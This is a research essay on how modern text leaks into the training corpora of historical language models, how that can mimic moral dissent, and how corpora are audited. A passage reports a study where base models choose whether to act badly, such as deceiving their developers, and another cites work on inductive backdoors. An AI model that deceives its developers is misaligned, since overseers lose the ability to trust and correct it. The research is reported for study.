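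A share of 20% is more than fifty times the upper estimate for the Polish corpus. However, 320,000 biographies with five random details each contain 1.6 million unrelated facts, and a moral judgement contains much less information. Allen-Zhu and Li's data has 67,200 equally likely birth dates, so each one carries about 16 bits. A yes-or-no verdict on a practice carries at most one bit and can help predict many different passages. A model should therefore need far less text to learn an attitude than to learn a million birth dates, but these experiments don't compare the two.

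Much smaller shares can leave a trace if the text is repeated. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each. The insertions made up 0.08% of the corpus, which is within Kocur's range. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters memorised some of this material, and memorised it better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the corpus. They could also forget text that stopped appearing partway through training. A historical model trained on its whole corpus repeatedly has less opportunity to forget leaked text.

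TypewriterLM may have learned from very few exposures to a text. Luo and colleagues trained it on 2.59 passes over its corpus, so a passage that occurs once in the corpus appeared two or three times in training. If the earlier version that gave a date for the Civil Rights Act was trained similarly, a few passes over the House Journal volume may have been enough for it to learn the date, though the volume could well mention the act more than once.

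### Text about how to behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour more directly, using text about AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a serious choice and acts well or badly. They then gave the base models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the bad one, such as deceiving its developers.

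| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios the added documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The same, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

About the same amount of added text lowered the rate by 36 percentage points in one case and raised it by 6 in the other, so quantity alone doesn't predict the effect. One reason may be that the web already contained many stories of dangerous AIs but few detailed accounts of an AI choosing well. Modern criticism of a practice that period authors took for granted would also be scarce in a historical corpus. The good examples also often described the AI considering the bad action before rejecting it, much as editors quote an old claim in a footnote and then answer it.

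The kind of text mattered too. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens of old fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a friendly AI. These stories worked far less well than documents about specific choices. If the same holds for historical models, a modern introduction that argues against slavery would change a model's answers more than a modern translation of a novel would. Most of the later text Kocur identified is translation.

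A much smaller share of added text also had an effect. In one version, the researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, about 0.09% of the model's training data, during the last billion tokens of base-model training. After instruction tuning, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. A fraction of a per cent can therefore matter, at least when it makes up half of the text at the end of training. Leaked prefaces are more likely to be scattered through a historical model's training.

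There are other reasons not to apply these percentages to historical models. Even 500 million tokens is about twenty times the upper estimate for the Polish corpus. Tice and colleagues also generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the first group, whereas leaked prefaces won't match an auditor's questions so closely. They could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, and a choice between two actions is a crude measure of values. Other research on planted text suggests that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can sometimes be enough, regardless of corpus size, but Tice and colleagues leave open whether this applies here.

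Model size also makes the comparison harder. Gu and colleagues found that larger models could learn from text that made up a smaller share of the training data. A small model, such as any of the Polish ones, may therefore learn nothing from leaked text that would affect a large model trained on the same corpus. A larger successor to talkie could show effects of leakage even if today's talkie shows none.

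Historical models are also trained for more passes over their text than many modern ones, because there is so little of it. Kocur compared how well the Polish models predicted their training text and unseen text after two passes. The gap was about 0.04 bits per token for the smallest model and 0.10 for the largest, a sign that the larger model had memorised more. Extra passes give both the leaked text and the period text around it another chance to affect the model.

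### When the leaked text is all about one subject

The share of the whole corpus can be misleading, because a question about one subject draws mainly on text related to that subject. Suppose that $r$ is the leaked share of the corpus, $c$ is the fraction of leaked text about the subject, and $s$ is the share of the whole corpus about it. Then:

$$\text{leaked share of the text on the subject} = \frac{r \times c}{s}$$

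If 0.04% of a corpus is leaked modern text, and a quarter of that text is about a subject that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, then a tenth of the corpus's text on that subject is modern.

Slave narratives, the memoirs of people who had escaped or been freed from slavery, are a good example because modern editions often have long introductions. A hypothetical corpus of 54 billion tokens, the size of TypewriterLM's, contains 100 slave narratives of 60,000 tokens each. Forty come from modern editions that the date filter missed, and each of these has a 15,000-token introduction, for a total of 600,000 tokens of introductions. The corpus also contains 900,000 tokens of old prefaces and reviews that discuss the narratives.

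| Part of the invented corpus | Size in tokens | Share that is modern introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54 billion | 0.001% |
| All text about slavery | 300 million | 0.2% |
| The narratives and all commentary on them | 7.5 million | 8% |
| Commentary on the narratives | 1.5 million | 40% |

The relevant row depends on the question. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong, the model can draw on a large abolitionist literature, and the introductions probably add little. If the user asks whether a former slave's account deserves as much trust as a planter's, the commentary on the narratives matters much more, and two-fifths of that commentary is modern. If the same 600,000 tokens were spread over forty unrelated subjects, each subject would have only 15,000, which would probably have no noticeable effect.

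Similar proportions occur in real corpora. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, make up only 0.07% of TypewriterLM's corpus but probably supply a large part of its speech by ordinary Londoners. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the added documents made up about 1% of the corpus but about a tenth of the text about AI, counting everything their keyword filter flagged.

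Concentrated leakage should matter most on subjects that period authors rarely wrote about. Kocur's residue includes eleven volumes of Marcel Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The French originals appeared between 1919 and 1923, when Proust published *Sodom and Gomorrah*, the part of his novel most concerned with homosexuality. Polish periodicals from before 1919 probably contain little sustained discussion of homosexuality, so a few volumes could make up much of the models' training text on the subject, even if fiction teaches attitudes less effectively than argument.

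### Can a few modern cues change the period a model answers from?

A small amount of text might also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tuned a modern model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples mentioned neither telegraphs nor nineteenth-century opinions, so the model had apparently generalized from the bird names to the period when they were used.

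This suggests that, in the opposite direction, a few modern cues, such as present-day place names or the way an assistant lays out an answer, might lead a historical model to answer moral questions from a later standpoint. If so, leaked text could affect a model's values without containing any moral judgement. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a historical model.

There is good reason to doubt that the result simply reverses. The modern model was trained on a great deal of nineteenth-century text and many later accounts of the period, so the bird names only had to trigger what it had already learned. A historical model has learned little or nothing of later attitudes, unless leaked text has taught it some. Modern cues might instead make it answer more like the latest authors in its corpus. A model with a 1930 cutoff could shift from the attitudes of the 1860s to those of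 the 1920s, and its answers would look more modern even if the corpus were clean.

Betley and colleagues also changed their model through tuning, which may be much more powerful than a cue in a user's question. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), naming a year in a modern model's instructions can change the year it states without changing the year its other predictions imply. Editing a small model's parameters moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight cases tested. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) reports that adjusting a modern model's internal activity made it better at predicting text from a chosen era. For historical models, modern answers used in instruction tuning are therefore a more likely cause of such a shift than a stray modern footnote among billions of tokens of old books.

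*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest existing tool for testing the idea. Each of its 866 questions, drawn from English texts of 1831 to 1930, specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. Another model estimates each answer's date from its style, as in Underwood's earlier tests of GPT-4o. Researchers could ask a historical model each question twice, adding a modern detail the second time, and see whether the style of its answers shifted to a later date. To test whether the model's values also shifted, they would need moral questions and readers who know the period.

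## How can leakage look like a model challenging its era?

Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff is asked whether women should have the vote, and it answers, "Yes. A woman who obeys the laws and pays the taxes has the same claim as a man to a voice in making them." The model could have learned this argument from a 1965 preface that leaked into its corpus, or from a 1908 suffrage pamphlet, but it seems to have rejected the politics of its sources because in 1913 women could not vote in British parliamentary elections or in most American states.

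There are at least seven ways to explain the answer, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | How the answer comes about | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Period dissent | The corpus contains suffragist writing, and the model continues in its manner | The same argument in texts that really date from before 1913 |
| Leaked later text | A later introduction or misdated volume treats votes for women as obviously right | The passage itself, or later words and facts in related answers |
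| Present-day tuning | A modern judge or modern example answers favoured egalitarian replies | The tuned model gives the answer much more often than its base model |
| Wording | The question supplies one side's premise or tone | The answer changes when the question leans the other way |
| Noise | A weak model drops a "not" and carries on from there | The answer seldom recurs, or its reason contradicts its verdict |
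| Misreading | The reader gives an old word its modern sense | Specialists in the period read the answer differently |
| Extension | The model applies a principle from its sources to a case where they never applied it | No text in the corpus draws the conclusion, and the model treats similar cases alike |

Several of these can be true at once. For instance, a leaked modern introduction to a suffragist's essays could make the model more likely to repeat the essays.

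### Questions, slips and misreadings

Small changes in a question can change which part of the corpus a model draws on. When Res Obscura asked talkie for a poem, capitalizing "Discoveries" seemed enough to produce Victorian rhymes, while a more modern prompt produced something closer to the 1920s. When asked who was president, talkie named Herbert Hoover in one answer and James Buchanan in another, with Lincoln expected to succeed Buchanan. A question about "the female franchise" might get an answer typical of the 1860s, and one about "votes for women" an answer typical of 1912. The second answer would look like dissent beside the first, though the model would only have drawn on different sources.

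How researchers select answers can have a similar effect. Yakura and colleagues warn that choices about prompts, items and responses can create the contrast that a study reports. They sampled talkie repeatedly on each item and prioritised the most frequent position, which is a sensible precaution. They also required each answer to be understandable in present-day words. That suits an experiment with living participants, but it probably favours answers that sound modern, so it is unsuitable for studies looking for dissent.

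Noise is a serious possibility with models this weak. Luo and colleagues measured scores of 27.9% for TypewriterLM and 23.9% for GPT-1900 on a school science test where most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. One surprising sentence about suffrage from such a model means little unless the model produces similar sentences repeatedly.

Readers make mistakes too. For *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), two researchers read 300 speeches and judged whether each supported women's political rights. Both knew historical political language and could see the surrounding debate, yet they disagreed about the speaker's position in 62 of the speeches. Some speakers held mixed views. In 1899 H. H. Asquith, the future prime minister, called it "intolerable to have women sitting in this House" but welcomed their influence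 in municipal work. A model that reproduced only the second of these views would seem to side with the suffragists.

Answers to the question about colonies can also be misread. In 1906 Dadabhai Naoroji, a former member of the British Parliament, told the Indian National Congress that it wanted self-government "like that of the United Kingdom or the Colonies". By "the Colonies" he meant places such as Canada and Australia, which ran their own affairs inside the empire. If a model says that India should have self-government, a present-day reader will probably take this as a call for independence, which is more than Naoroji asked for.

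### What dissenters had already written

Mary Wollstonecraft wrote in 1792 that "women ought to have representatives", 121 years before the model's cutoff. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill called the legal subordination of women "wrong in itself, and now one of the chief hindrances to human improvement". A model that gives the answer about laws and taxes could have learned it without a modern source, since suffragists had used that argument for decades.

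Some of these writers had themselves extended an older principle. The Nation's Report Card's *1920*, a reading passage from the American national school assessment, recounts how Elizabeth Cady Stanton modelled her manifesto for the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 on the Declaration of Independence. She changed the statement that all men are created equal to say "all men and women". Her demand for the vote shocked even some of her supporters. A model that now applies the Declaration to women repeats a step found in its corpus from 1848 onward.

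Abolitionists made the same kind of connection. In 1837, Angelina Grimké defended women who spoke in public, writing, "I recognize no rights but human rights." Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, spoke for Stanton's resolution at Seneca Falls, and the motto of his newspaper began "Right is of no sex".

Criticism of empire is also old. In his 1793 pamphlet *Emancipate Your Colonies!*, Jeremy Bentham asked the French revolutionary assembly, "You choose your own government: why are not other people to choose theirs?" In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Mohandas Gandhi accused moderate nationalists of wanting "English rule without the Englishman". The government of Bombay banned the book the following year, so a corpus drawn from British and American libraries may well contain Bentham's pamphlet but not Gandhi's book.

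Support for women's suffrage was not rare in some kinds of text. Khursheed and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the House of Commons speeches about women's political rights.

| Years | Relevant speeches | For | Against | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1899 | 452 | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 1900–1918 | 964 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| After 1950 | 787 | 92% | 6% | 2% |

Khursheed and colleagues find it paradoxical that reform took so long when 74% of relevant speeches favoured it. But they counted speeches, not members or votes, and supporters had more reason to raise the subject. The 1900–1918 row also includes five years after a 1913 cutoff. Speeches are still the relevant measure for a language model, because it learns from text, not votes. TypewriterLM's corpus includes 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debate, in which speeches for women's suffrage were ordinary. The last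 row suggests why leakage is still a danger on this subject, because period text contains arguments for both sides, whereas nearly all later text supports one side.

A model can seem to challenge its era when it is only repeating a minority view from its training data. Training makes a model reproduce the range of its sources, including uncommon views. Suppose that 5% of a corpus's text on suffrage is in favour and the model reproduces that proportion exactly. Someone who asks it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in favour ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and could publish that answer as a machine's challenge to its age. The answer would still be repeating a view already in the corpus, even if it put Mill's argument for suffrage in new words.

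Period dissent also varied by issue, even within one author. Mill supported votes for women, but he had worked for the East India Company and thought despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if it improved them. A model that answers like a reformer on votes for women and like an imperialist on India could therefore be repeating Mill on both issues.

Whether an answer counts as dissent depends on whose views it is compared with. Göttlich and colleagues invited readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people of 1913 about gender roles or empire. A commenter in *On what data is it trained?*, an online discussion of their models, objected that text up to 1913 includes much that is far older. TypewriterLM's corpus is concentrated between 1800 and 1900 and comes mostly from American and British sources. An answer that many people in London would have accepted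 in 1912 can therefore look like dissent when compared with most of the corpus. Underwood and colleagues doubt that models trained on the past can represent any specific vantage point, and they want questions to name one, such as an Indian historian of the 1920s. A call for Indian freedom would hardly be surprising from that historian.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has ruled out wording, noise and misreading. Three possibilities remain for the answer about votes: the model extends principles, it repeats period dissent, or leakage or tuning has affected it on this subject. Bayes' rule combines how likely each seemed beforehand with how readily it would produce the answer:

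$$P(i \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{w_i\,c_i}{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the researcher gave explanation $i$ before seeing the answer, and $c_i$ is the chance that the model would give this answer if explanation $i$ were correct. The numbers below are made up.

| Explanation | Weight before | Chance of the answer | Probability after | The same, after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
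| Extension | 0.10 | 0.3 | 11% | 29% |
| Period dissent | 0.50 | 0.1 | 18% | 48% |
| Leakage or tuning | 0.40 | 0.5 | 71% | 24% |

At first leakage or tuning is much the likeliest explanation, although the researcher initially thought period dissent more probable. It gains because later text and modern judges favour the answer so heavily. Then an audit of the corpus and the tuning finds almost nothing, and the researcher lowers the third weight from 0.40 to 0.05. (The weights no longer add up to 1, but the formula divides by their total effect, so this doesn't matter. The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

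The clean audit nearly triples the probability of extension, but period dissent remains the most likely. Even a perfect audit, with a third weight of zero, would give extension 37.5% and period dissent 62.5%, because removing later text leaves Mill in the corpus.

For suffrage, 0.1 is probably too low a chance for period dissent, because members of Parliament often spoke in favour. If the chance is 0.3, period dissent rises to 73% after the audit and extension falls to 15%, so votes for women are a poor subject for showing extension, even with a clean corpus. Extension becomes more likely only if the researcher also searches the period texts and finds that they rarely or never make the argument. If such a search lowers the weight of period dissent from 0.50 to 0.10, and its chance is set back to 0.1, extension leads with 46%, against 38% for leakage or tuning and 15% for period dissent.

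### When a real extension sounds modern

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a model's real extension of its era's ideas as leakage. Suppose the 1913 model, asked about the colonies, generates the sentence "A people that claims to govern itself by right cannot claim to govern another by force," and this claim appears nowhere in its corpus. The model could have derived it from two premises that were common before 1913, that self-government is a right and that rights don't depend on strength. Yet anyone who knows the speeches of the 1950s and 1960s will think of decolonisation and suspect a leak.

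People are poor judges of what sounds modern. Grimké's "human rights" could be mistaken for a phrase from the United Nations, which published its declaration on the subject in 1948, more than a century after her letter. An auditor who searched for the phrase as a sign of leakage would wrongly flag her letter.

Genuine period support for women was sometimes condescending, though less often than readers may expect. In 1867, for example, Sir George Bowyer wanted women to vote by paper because it would be "manifestly indecorous for them to attend the hustings". But Khursheed and colleagues found sexism of any kind in only 21% of the speeches that supported women's political rights over the two centuries. Their classifier misses about half of what human readers would flag, so the true share may be twice as high, which would still leave more than half the speeches with none. A model trained on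 a clean corpus could therefore support suffrage without condescension.

Treating every modern-sounding answer as a leak also makes the research circular. Only old-fashioned answers would remain, so the researcher would conclude that historical models never get beyond old-fashioned opinions. If developers filtered the corpus the same way, they would delete the most radical period writing as suspected contamination, and the next model would actually be more conformist than its era.

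### Talkie on the future of India

An answer that fits the model's era is weak evidence that its corpus is clean. A user reported asking talkie who ruled India and whether the country would ever be free. Talkie named King George V and answered that it was "certain that India will never be free from British rule" and that most Indians were perfectly contented.

The model had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, so later text had certainly reached it, even though this reply sounds very unlike a product of later text. Leaked text on American politics need not mention India, and even a leaked history of Indian independence might have less influence than thousands of imperial books on the same question. The reply also misses dissent from before the cutoff, since the Indian National Congress had made complete independence its goal in December 1929.

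It is also as much a forecast as a judgement, since someone who wanted India to be free could have thought in 1930 that it never would be. The claim that Indians were contented is closer to a defence of British rule, but one reply is still weak evidence of how the model would answer if asked whether that rule was just.

A conformist answer is only weak evidence against leakage or tuning. Under the invented numbers from the suffrage case, if leakage or tuning produces the dissenting answer half the time, a conformist answer would lower the probability of leakage or tuning only from 40% to about 28%. Repeating the question may not reveal a faint leak, because a model that gives a leaked opinion one time in ten will still give ten conformist answers in a row about 35% of the time.

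### Why larger models confuse the matter

Larger models retain more of their training data, including any modern material that has leaked into it. A larger historical model may therefore dissent from its era more often than a smaller one even if it reasons no better. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about dated events and counted the answers that gave correct information not contained in the question.

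| Tuned model | Parameters | Knew events before its cutoff | Knew events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The two largest models recall the most in both columns, but this doesn't show that their corpora contain more leaks. Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM recall so little overall that they would show hardly any leaks even if their training text contained many. The last column is also based on very few answers, about nine for talkie and one for Mr. Chatterbox, and the models differ in corpus, cutoff and tuning as well as size.

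A model can also recall more after tuning without any change in size. Talkie's base model showed knowledge of 8.8% of events before its cutoff and 0.3% of those after it, while the chat version showed knowledge of 53.3% and 0.9%. So dissent that first appears after tuning does not necessarily come from the tuner's values.

When a model's dissent from its era grows with its size, three explanations fit about equally well. The larger model may recall more leaked introductions, it may recall more of Wollstonecraft and Mill, or it may be better at applying a principle consistently. A leak that a small model was too limited to learn, such as the volume behind TypewriterLM's answer on the Civil Rights Act, could look like moral progress when it shows up in a larger model's answers. Plotting dissent against model size can't separate these explanations.

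Larger models also write better, which can make prejudice look like moderation. Kocur prompted two of the Polish models with the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter model produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model wrote in the style of a demographer, which a hasty reader might mistake for a more enlightened view. But its statistics were invented, and within three lines it gave figures of 700,000 foreign Jews and 82,000 in the whole province. There was only one sample from each model, so even the difference in tone may be due to chance.

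### Could such a model reach a new moral position?

The way reformers worked is a good argument that a model trained on historical text could challenge its era. Stanton changed a few words in the Declaration of Independence, and Bentham asked the French to grant others what they had claimed for themselves. In both cases the principle was already in print, and the reformer applied it to people its authors had left out. Language models can also build something new from old uses of a phrase, as one of Fittschen and colleagues' models apparently did with "the end of the line".

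A corpus that ends in 1913 also records many extensions of rights to new groups. Britain had admitted Catholics and then Jews to Parliament, abolished slavery in its colonies and given many working men the vote. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach, 2023) finds a widening of moral concern in the statistics of language. A model capable of learning that pattern might extend it to a group that nobody had yet defended. It would be unfair to demand that the result owe nothing to earlier texts, since Wollstonecraft drew on the political philosophy of her century and her work is not considered merely derivative.

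One reason to expect a model to reproduce its era's views is that training rewards it for continuing text as its sources would. Kocur treats the antisemitic output as evidence that the Polish models learned their period's writing without sanitising it. Training also does not reward consistency across subjects. The corpus already contains a reply to every proposed extension of a principle, as when Mill exempts "barbarians" from the liberty he claims for everyone else. A model has to continue with either the principle or the exception, and training favours whichever appears more often in its sources.

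Yakura and colleagues' participants noticed that what talkie said about equality in general was inconsistent with its verdicts on particular groups, which supports this second view. Reformers had applied the general principle to those groups, and their arguments were available in print, but talkie did not reliably do the same. However, this is only one model, and its 13 billion parameters make it small by present standards, so its inconsistency doesn't show that a larger model would fail too.

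The argument from trends is also limited, because enthusiasm for eugenics was growing before 1913 along with concern for excluded groups. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and London hosted the first international eugenics congress in 1912. A model that extended the tendencies of its sources might have argued for freeing the colonies, or for sterilising far more people than anyone had yet proposed. Either would be a new moral position, but a present-day reader would be tempted to call only the first one moral reasoning.

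## How can a corpus be audited before training?

A model's dissenting answer can have many explanations, so it helps to rule out leaked text before training. Auditing early also takes less work, because a developer who finds a modern preface before training can delete the file instead of having to retrain the model or accept the leak.

Kocur gives an unusually full account of such an audit, on the corpus behind the Polish Wieszcz-XIX models. The audit started with 298,102 files that catalogues dated between 1800 and 1918. Kocur treated those dates as unverified and ran the audit before preparing the text for training, so the models were not trained on flagged documents.

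### Words that should not be there

The audit used a list of strings that a Polish text from 1918 or earlier should not contain. Some refer to later people and things, such as Hitler, the Gestapo and the *kołchoz*, a Soviet collective farm. Others come from publishers and libraries, such as "copyright", "all rights reserved", "microfilm" and the digit pattern of an ISBN, the number that identifies a modern book. A single match excluded the whole document.

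Deciding which words belong on the list is hard. Kocur checked it against control terms, which sound modern but belong to the period. *Telefon* occurs in 72,719 of the files and *aeroplan* in 6,391. Reading the candidate terms in context then removed more than it added. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914. The Polish words for tank and airfield were in print by 1918, and news reports of 1917 and 1918 mentioned Bolsheviks and soviets. Political agitators used the phrase *Polska Rzeczpospolita Ludowa* (Polish People's Republic), later the name of the communist state, between 1905 and 1907.

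If that phrase had stayed on the list, the audit would have deleted revolutionary writing from 1905 on the suspicion that it was printed in the 1950s. Radical writing is especially prone to this mistake because radicals name the institutions they want before those institutions exist. A careless word list can therefore remove period dissent along with leaks.

The rule on the word "copyright" may also have wrongly excluded some books printed for Polish emigrants in Chicago or New York, because American law required a copyright notice in books long before 1918.

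### Evidence that counts only as support

Some markers are too unreliable to justify excluding a document on their own. Digital libraries print web addresses on genuine period pages, and one misread letter turns *internat*, a school boarding house, into "internet". Kocur's rule excludes a document with such a marker only if at least half of the relevant word endings have the later *-cja* spelling.

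Late years also need support. The audit counted years after 1918 in phrases such as "w roku 1925" ("in the year 1925"). Two of its rules exclude a document if at least 80% of the endings have the later spelling, and three exclude it if at least 20% do.

The rule is this cautious because scanning software misreads digits and old texts sometimes mention future years. The scan of one encyclopedia has 1989 where the page has 1289. A loan agreement of 1908 scheduled repayments up to 1968, an act of 1911 gave estimates for a canal from 1923 onwards, and a humorous story of 1905 was set in 1953. Kocur kept 249 documents in the corpus that had at least three late years but mostly older spelling, and put them on a published review list.

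A cruder rule that deleted every book with several late years would do more damage in English. It would remove Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, an American novel of 1888 that is set largely in the year 2000 and uses that setting to attack the inequality of Bellamy's own day. It would also remove other utopias in which period authors criticised their society.

Spelling is weak evidence of a leak because each periodical had its own habits. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the later ending 5% of the time and *Dziennik Polski* used it 98% of the time. Confirmed leaks used it 88% to 100% of the time, so *Dziennik Polski* looks like a leak by spelling alone.

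The date check ran after a cleaning program had deleted lines that consisted mostly of numbers and symbols. Those lines contained 47% of all four-digit strings between 1919 and 2029. Many were probably prices or quantities, but some may have been dates that would have revealed a later document. A developer can avoid this loss by searching for dates before cleaning.

### Provenance, duplicates and a last reading

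A modern book that contains no modern vocabulary passes all of these checks. Kocur therefore traced the sources of 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The archive's date field flagged none of them. Another 27 were user uploads with no rights statement. These passed every content check, and Kocur kept them.

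Before any of these checks, Kocur had removed near-duplicates from the full set of files. This matters for leakage because a leaked text that occurs five times has five times as many chances to influence the model. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and compares the sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, and Kocur counted two documents as duplicates from 0.8 upwards. Comparing every pair of files directly would take about 44 billion comparisons. The program instead reduces each document to 64 numbers, in eight groups of eight, so that any one number matches between two documents with probability $J$. It compares only pairs that agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

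$$1-(1-J^8)^8$$

The probability of detecting a pair is 0.99 at a similarity of 0.9 but only 0.77 at 0.8, so the method misses some pairs near the threshold. It removed 418 documents, mostly repeated uploads of one scan and newspaper issues with several catalogue numbers.

Kocur kept the longest document from each group of duplicates. This is a sensible way to avoid incomplete copies, but it can favor copies with modern editorial additions. If two copies of a book differ only in that one has a modern introduction, deduplication would keep that copy because it is longer and delete the clean one. By the formula, the introduction can add up to a quarter of the original's length before the pair's similarity drops below 0.8 and they no longer count as duplicates.

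Finally, Kocur read documents in areas where the rules seemed likely to fail, including some just short of a threshold. This turned up 32 empty files and one real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations with the Supreme Belarusian Council in the spring of 1920. The pamphlet contained two late years, but only 68% of its endings had the later spelling.

| Reason for exclusion | Documents |
|---|---|
| Weak markers such as web addresses, supported by spelling | 1,532 |
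| Publishers' and libraries' notices | 900 |
| Late years, supported by spelling | 525 |
| Strong markers such as "hitler" | 450 |
| Near-duplicates | 418 |
| Catalogue of the library Wolne Lektury | 277 |
| Final reading | 33 |
| Provenance | 13 |
| All reasons, counting each document once | 3,733 |

The exclusions came to 2.47% of the bytes. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to 0, and the number containing "copyright" from 641 to 0, but the rule guarantees these zeros because it deletes every document with either word. Mentions of years from the 1920s to the 1950s are better evidence, since a late year alone did not exclude a document. They fell by 46 to 72%, depending on the decade, and Kocur judged from reading that the remaining mentions were mostly misread digits and genuine references to the future.

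### The 90 documents that passed

Wolne Lektury needed separate treatment because the library modernises spelling and adds ISBNs to old works, which makes the content rules useless. Kocur instead used the library's classification by literary period to remove everything from the interwar period, along with a few translations identified by hand. But the classification describes the original work, so a recent translation of a nineteenth-century novel counts as nineteenth-century.

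After training, Kocur found that 90 of the 2,714 remaining documents were certainly later text, namely the copyrighted translations and the volumes of Proust. They give the lower figure for the residue, 0.04% of the corpus. The upper figure, 0.38%, adds every translation whose translator lived past 1918 and every other work whose author did. Many of these translators and authors must have written the text before 1919, so the true figure for this library is probably well below 0.38%.

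Both percentages are shares of the whole corpus, and Wolne Lektury supplies only about 0.7% of it, so at the upper figure roughly half of the library's text would be late. The estimate covers only this library. Kocur acknowledges a further risk in the scanned documents, which make up the other 99% of the corpus, but does not quantify it.

A random sample could put an upper limit on the share of documents from after the cutoff. If a reader dates $n$ randomly chosen documents and finds none that late, the true share is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. (This follows from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for a small share $p$.) Three hundred clean documents would give a limit of 1%, which still allows for about 2,900 late documents among the 291,655 scanned. A limit of 0.04% would take 7,500 clean documents. That is a lot of reading, although many are newspaper issues that a reader could date at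 a glance.

### Scores for whole documents

Levine and colleagues used a different method for talkie, a classifier that scores each document by its n-grams. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, such as "in terms of". They don't publish the details, but a simple classifier of this kind first counts how often each n-gram occurs in texts known to be early and in texts known to be late. It then scores a new document by averaging over its $N$ n-grams:

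$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(g_i \mid \text{late})}{P(g_i \mid \text{early})}$$

Here $P(g_i \mid \text{late})$ is the frequency of the $i$-th n-gram in the late texts. N-grams that are more common in late texts raise the score, and those more common in early texts lower it. The developer excludes documents that score above a threshold, such as zero.

Unlike a word list, the classifier can combine thousands of faint signs that would prove nothing individually. But because it averages over the whole text, it can miss short modern passages. Suppose that period prose scores −0.2 on average and modern prose scores +0.3. A period memoir of 100,000 words that includes a 100-word modern footnote would score −0.1995, almost the same as without the footnote. A modern introduction of 3,000 words would raise the score only to −0.185. The score would not reach zero until modern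 text made up 40% of the book.

Scoring each page separately makes the same footnote easier to detect. On a 300-word page, it raises the score from −0.2 to about −0.03, which is still below zero but far above the scores of neighbouring pages. Page-level scoring also produces more false alarms, because the scores of short passages vary a good deal by chance. Talkie's 260 billion tokens would make 650 million pages of 400 tokens, so an error rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag 650,000 pages.

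Levine and colleagues are developing more advanced classifiers for future versions of talkie.

For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues use rules that delete particular lines, such as library stamps and web addresses, and keep the rest of the book. This loses much less period text than excluding a whole document over one notice. But the rules they list include no search for later names, and a search for "Czecho-Slovakia" would have exposed one of the misdated serial volumes that the rules missed. The two approaches work well together, since an audit can use names and dates to identify late documents and line rules to clean early ones.

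### Why a plain essay on equality passes

Suppose that someone reissued an anti-slavery sermon of 1840 in 1955, with an essay in front of it that includes this passage:

> A dark skin does not make a man less of a man. His children should learn in the same schoolroom as mine, and his vote should weigh as much as my own.

If the catalogue gives only 1840, the date filter keeps the book. The passage contains no name, year or notice from a later period, so Kocur's word and date rules would find nothing in it. English spelling would not help either. An n-gram classifier might detect a difference in rhythm, but abolitionists used much the same words, and the sermon that follows would dilute the score. TypewriterLM's rules would remove the library's stamp and leave the essay. Kocur's provenance check could catch the book only if the copy came from a collection that the auditor already knew to be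 modern.

A present-day language model might recognise modern values in a passage, but only if its instructions cover more than facts. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a filter for instruction-tuning data in which gpt-5-nano reads each example and rejects those with time-sensitive content. The instructions limit this to factual claims that could become outdated. A statement that all races deserve the same schools makes no such claim, so it should pass. The filter can also admit later facts. Its instructions give "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example of timeless text, because the sentence will stay true. React 18 is software from 2022, so the sentence would leak later information to a model with an earlier cutoff.

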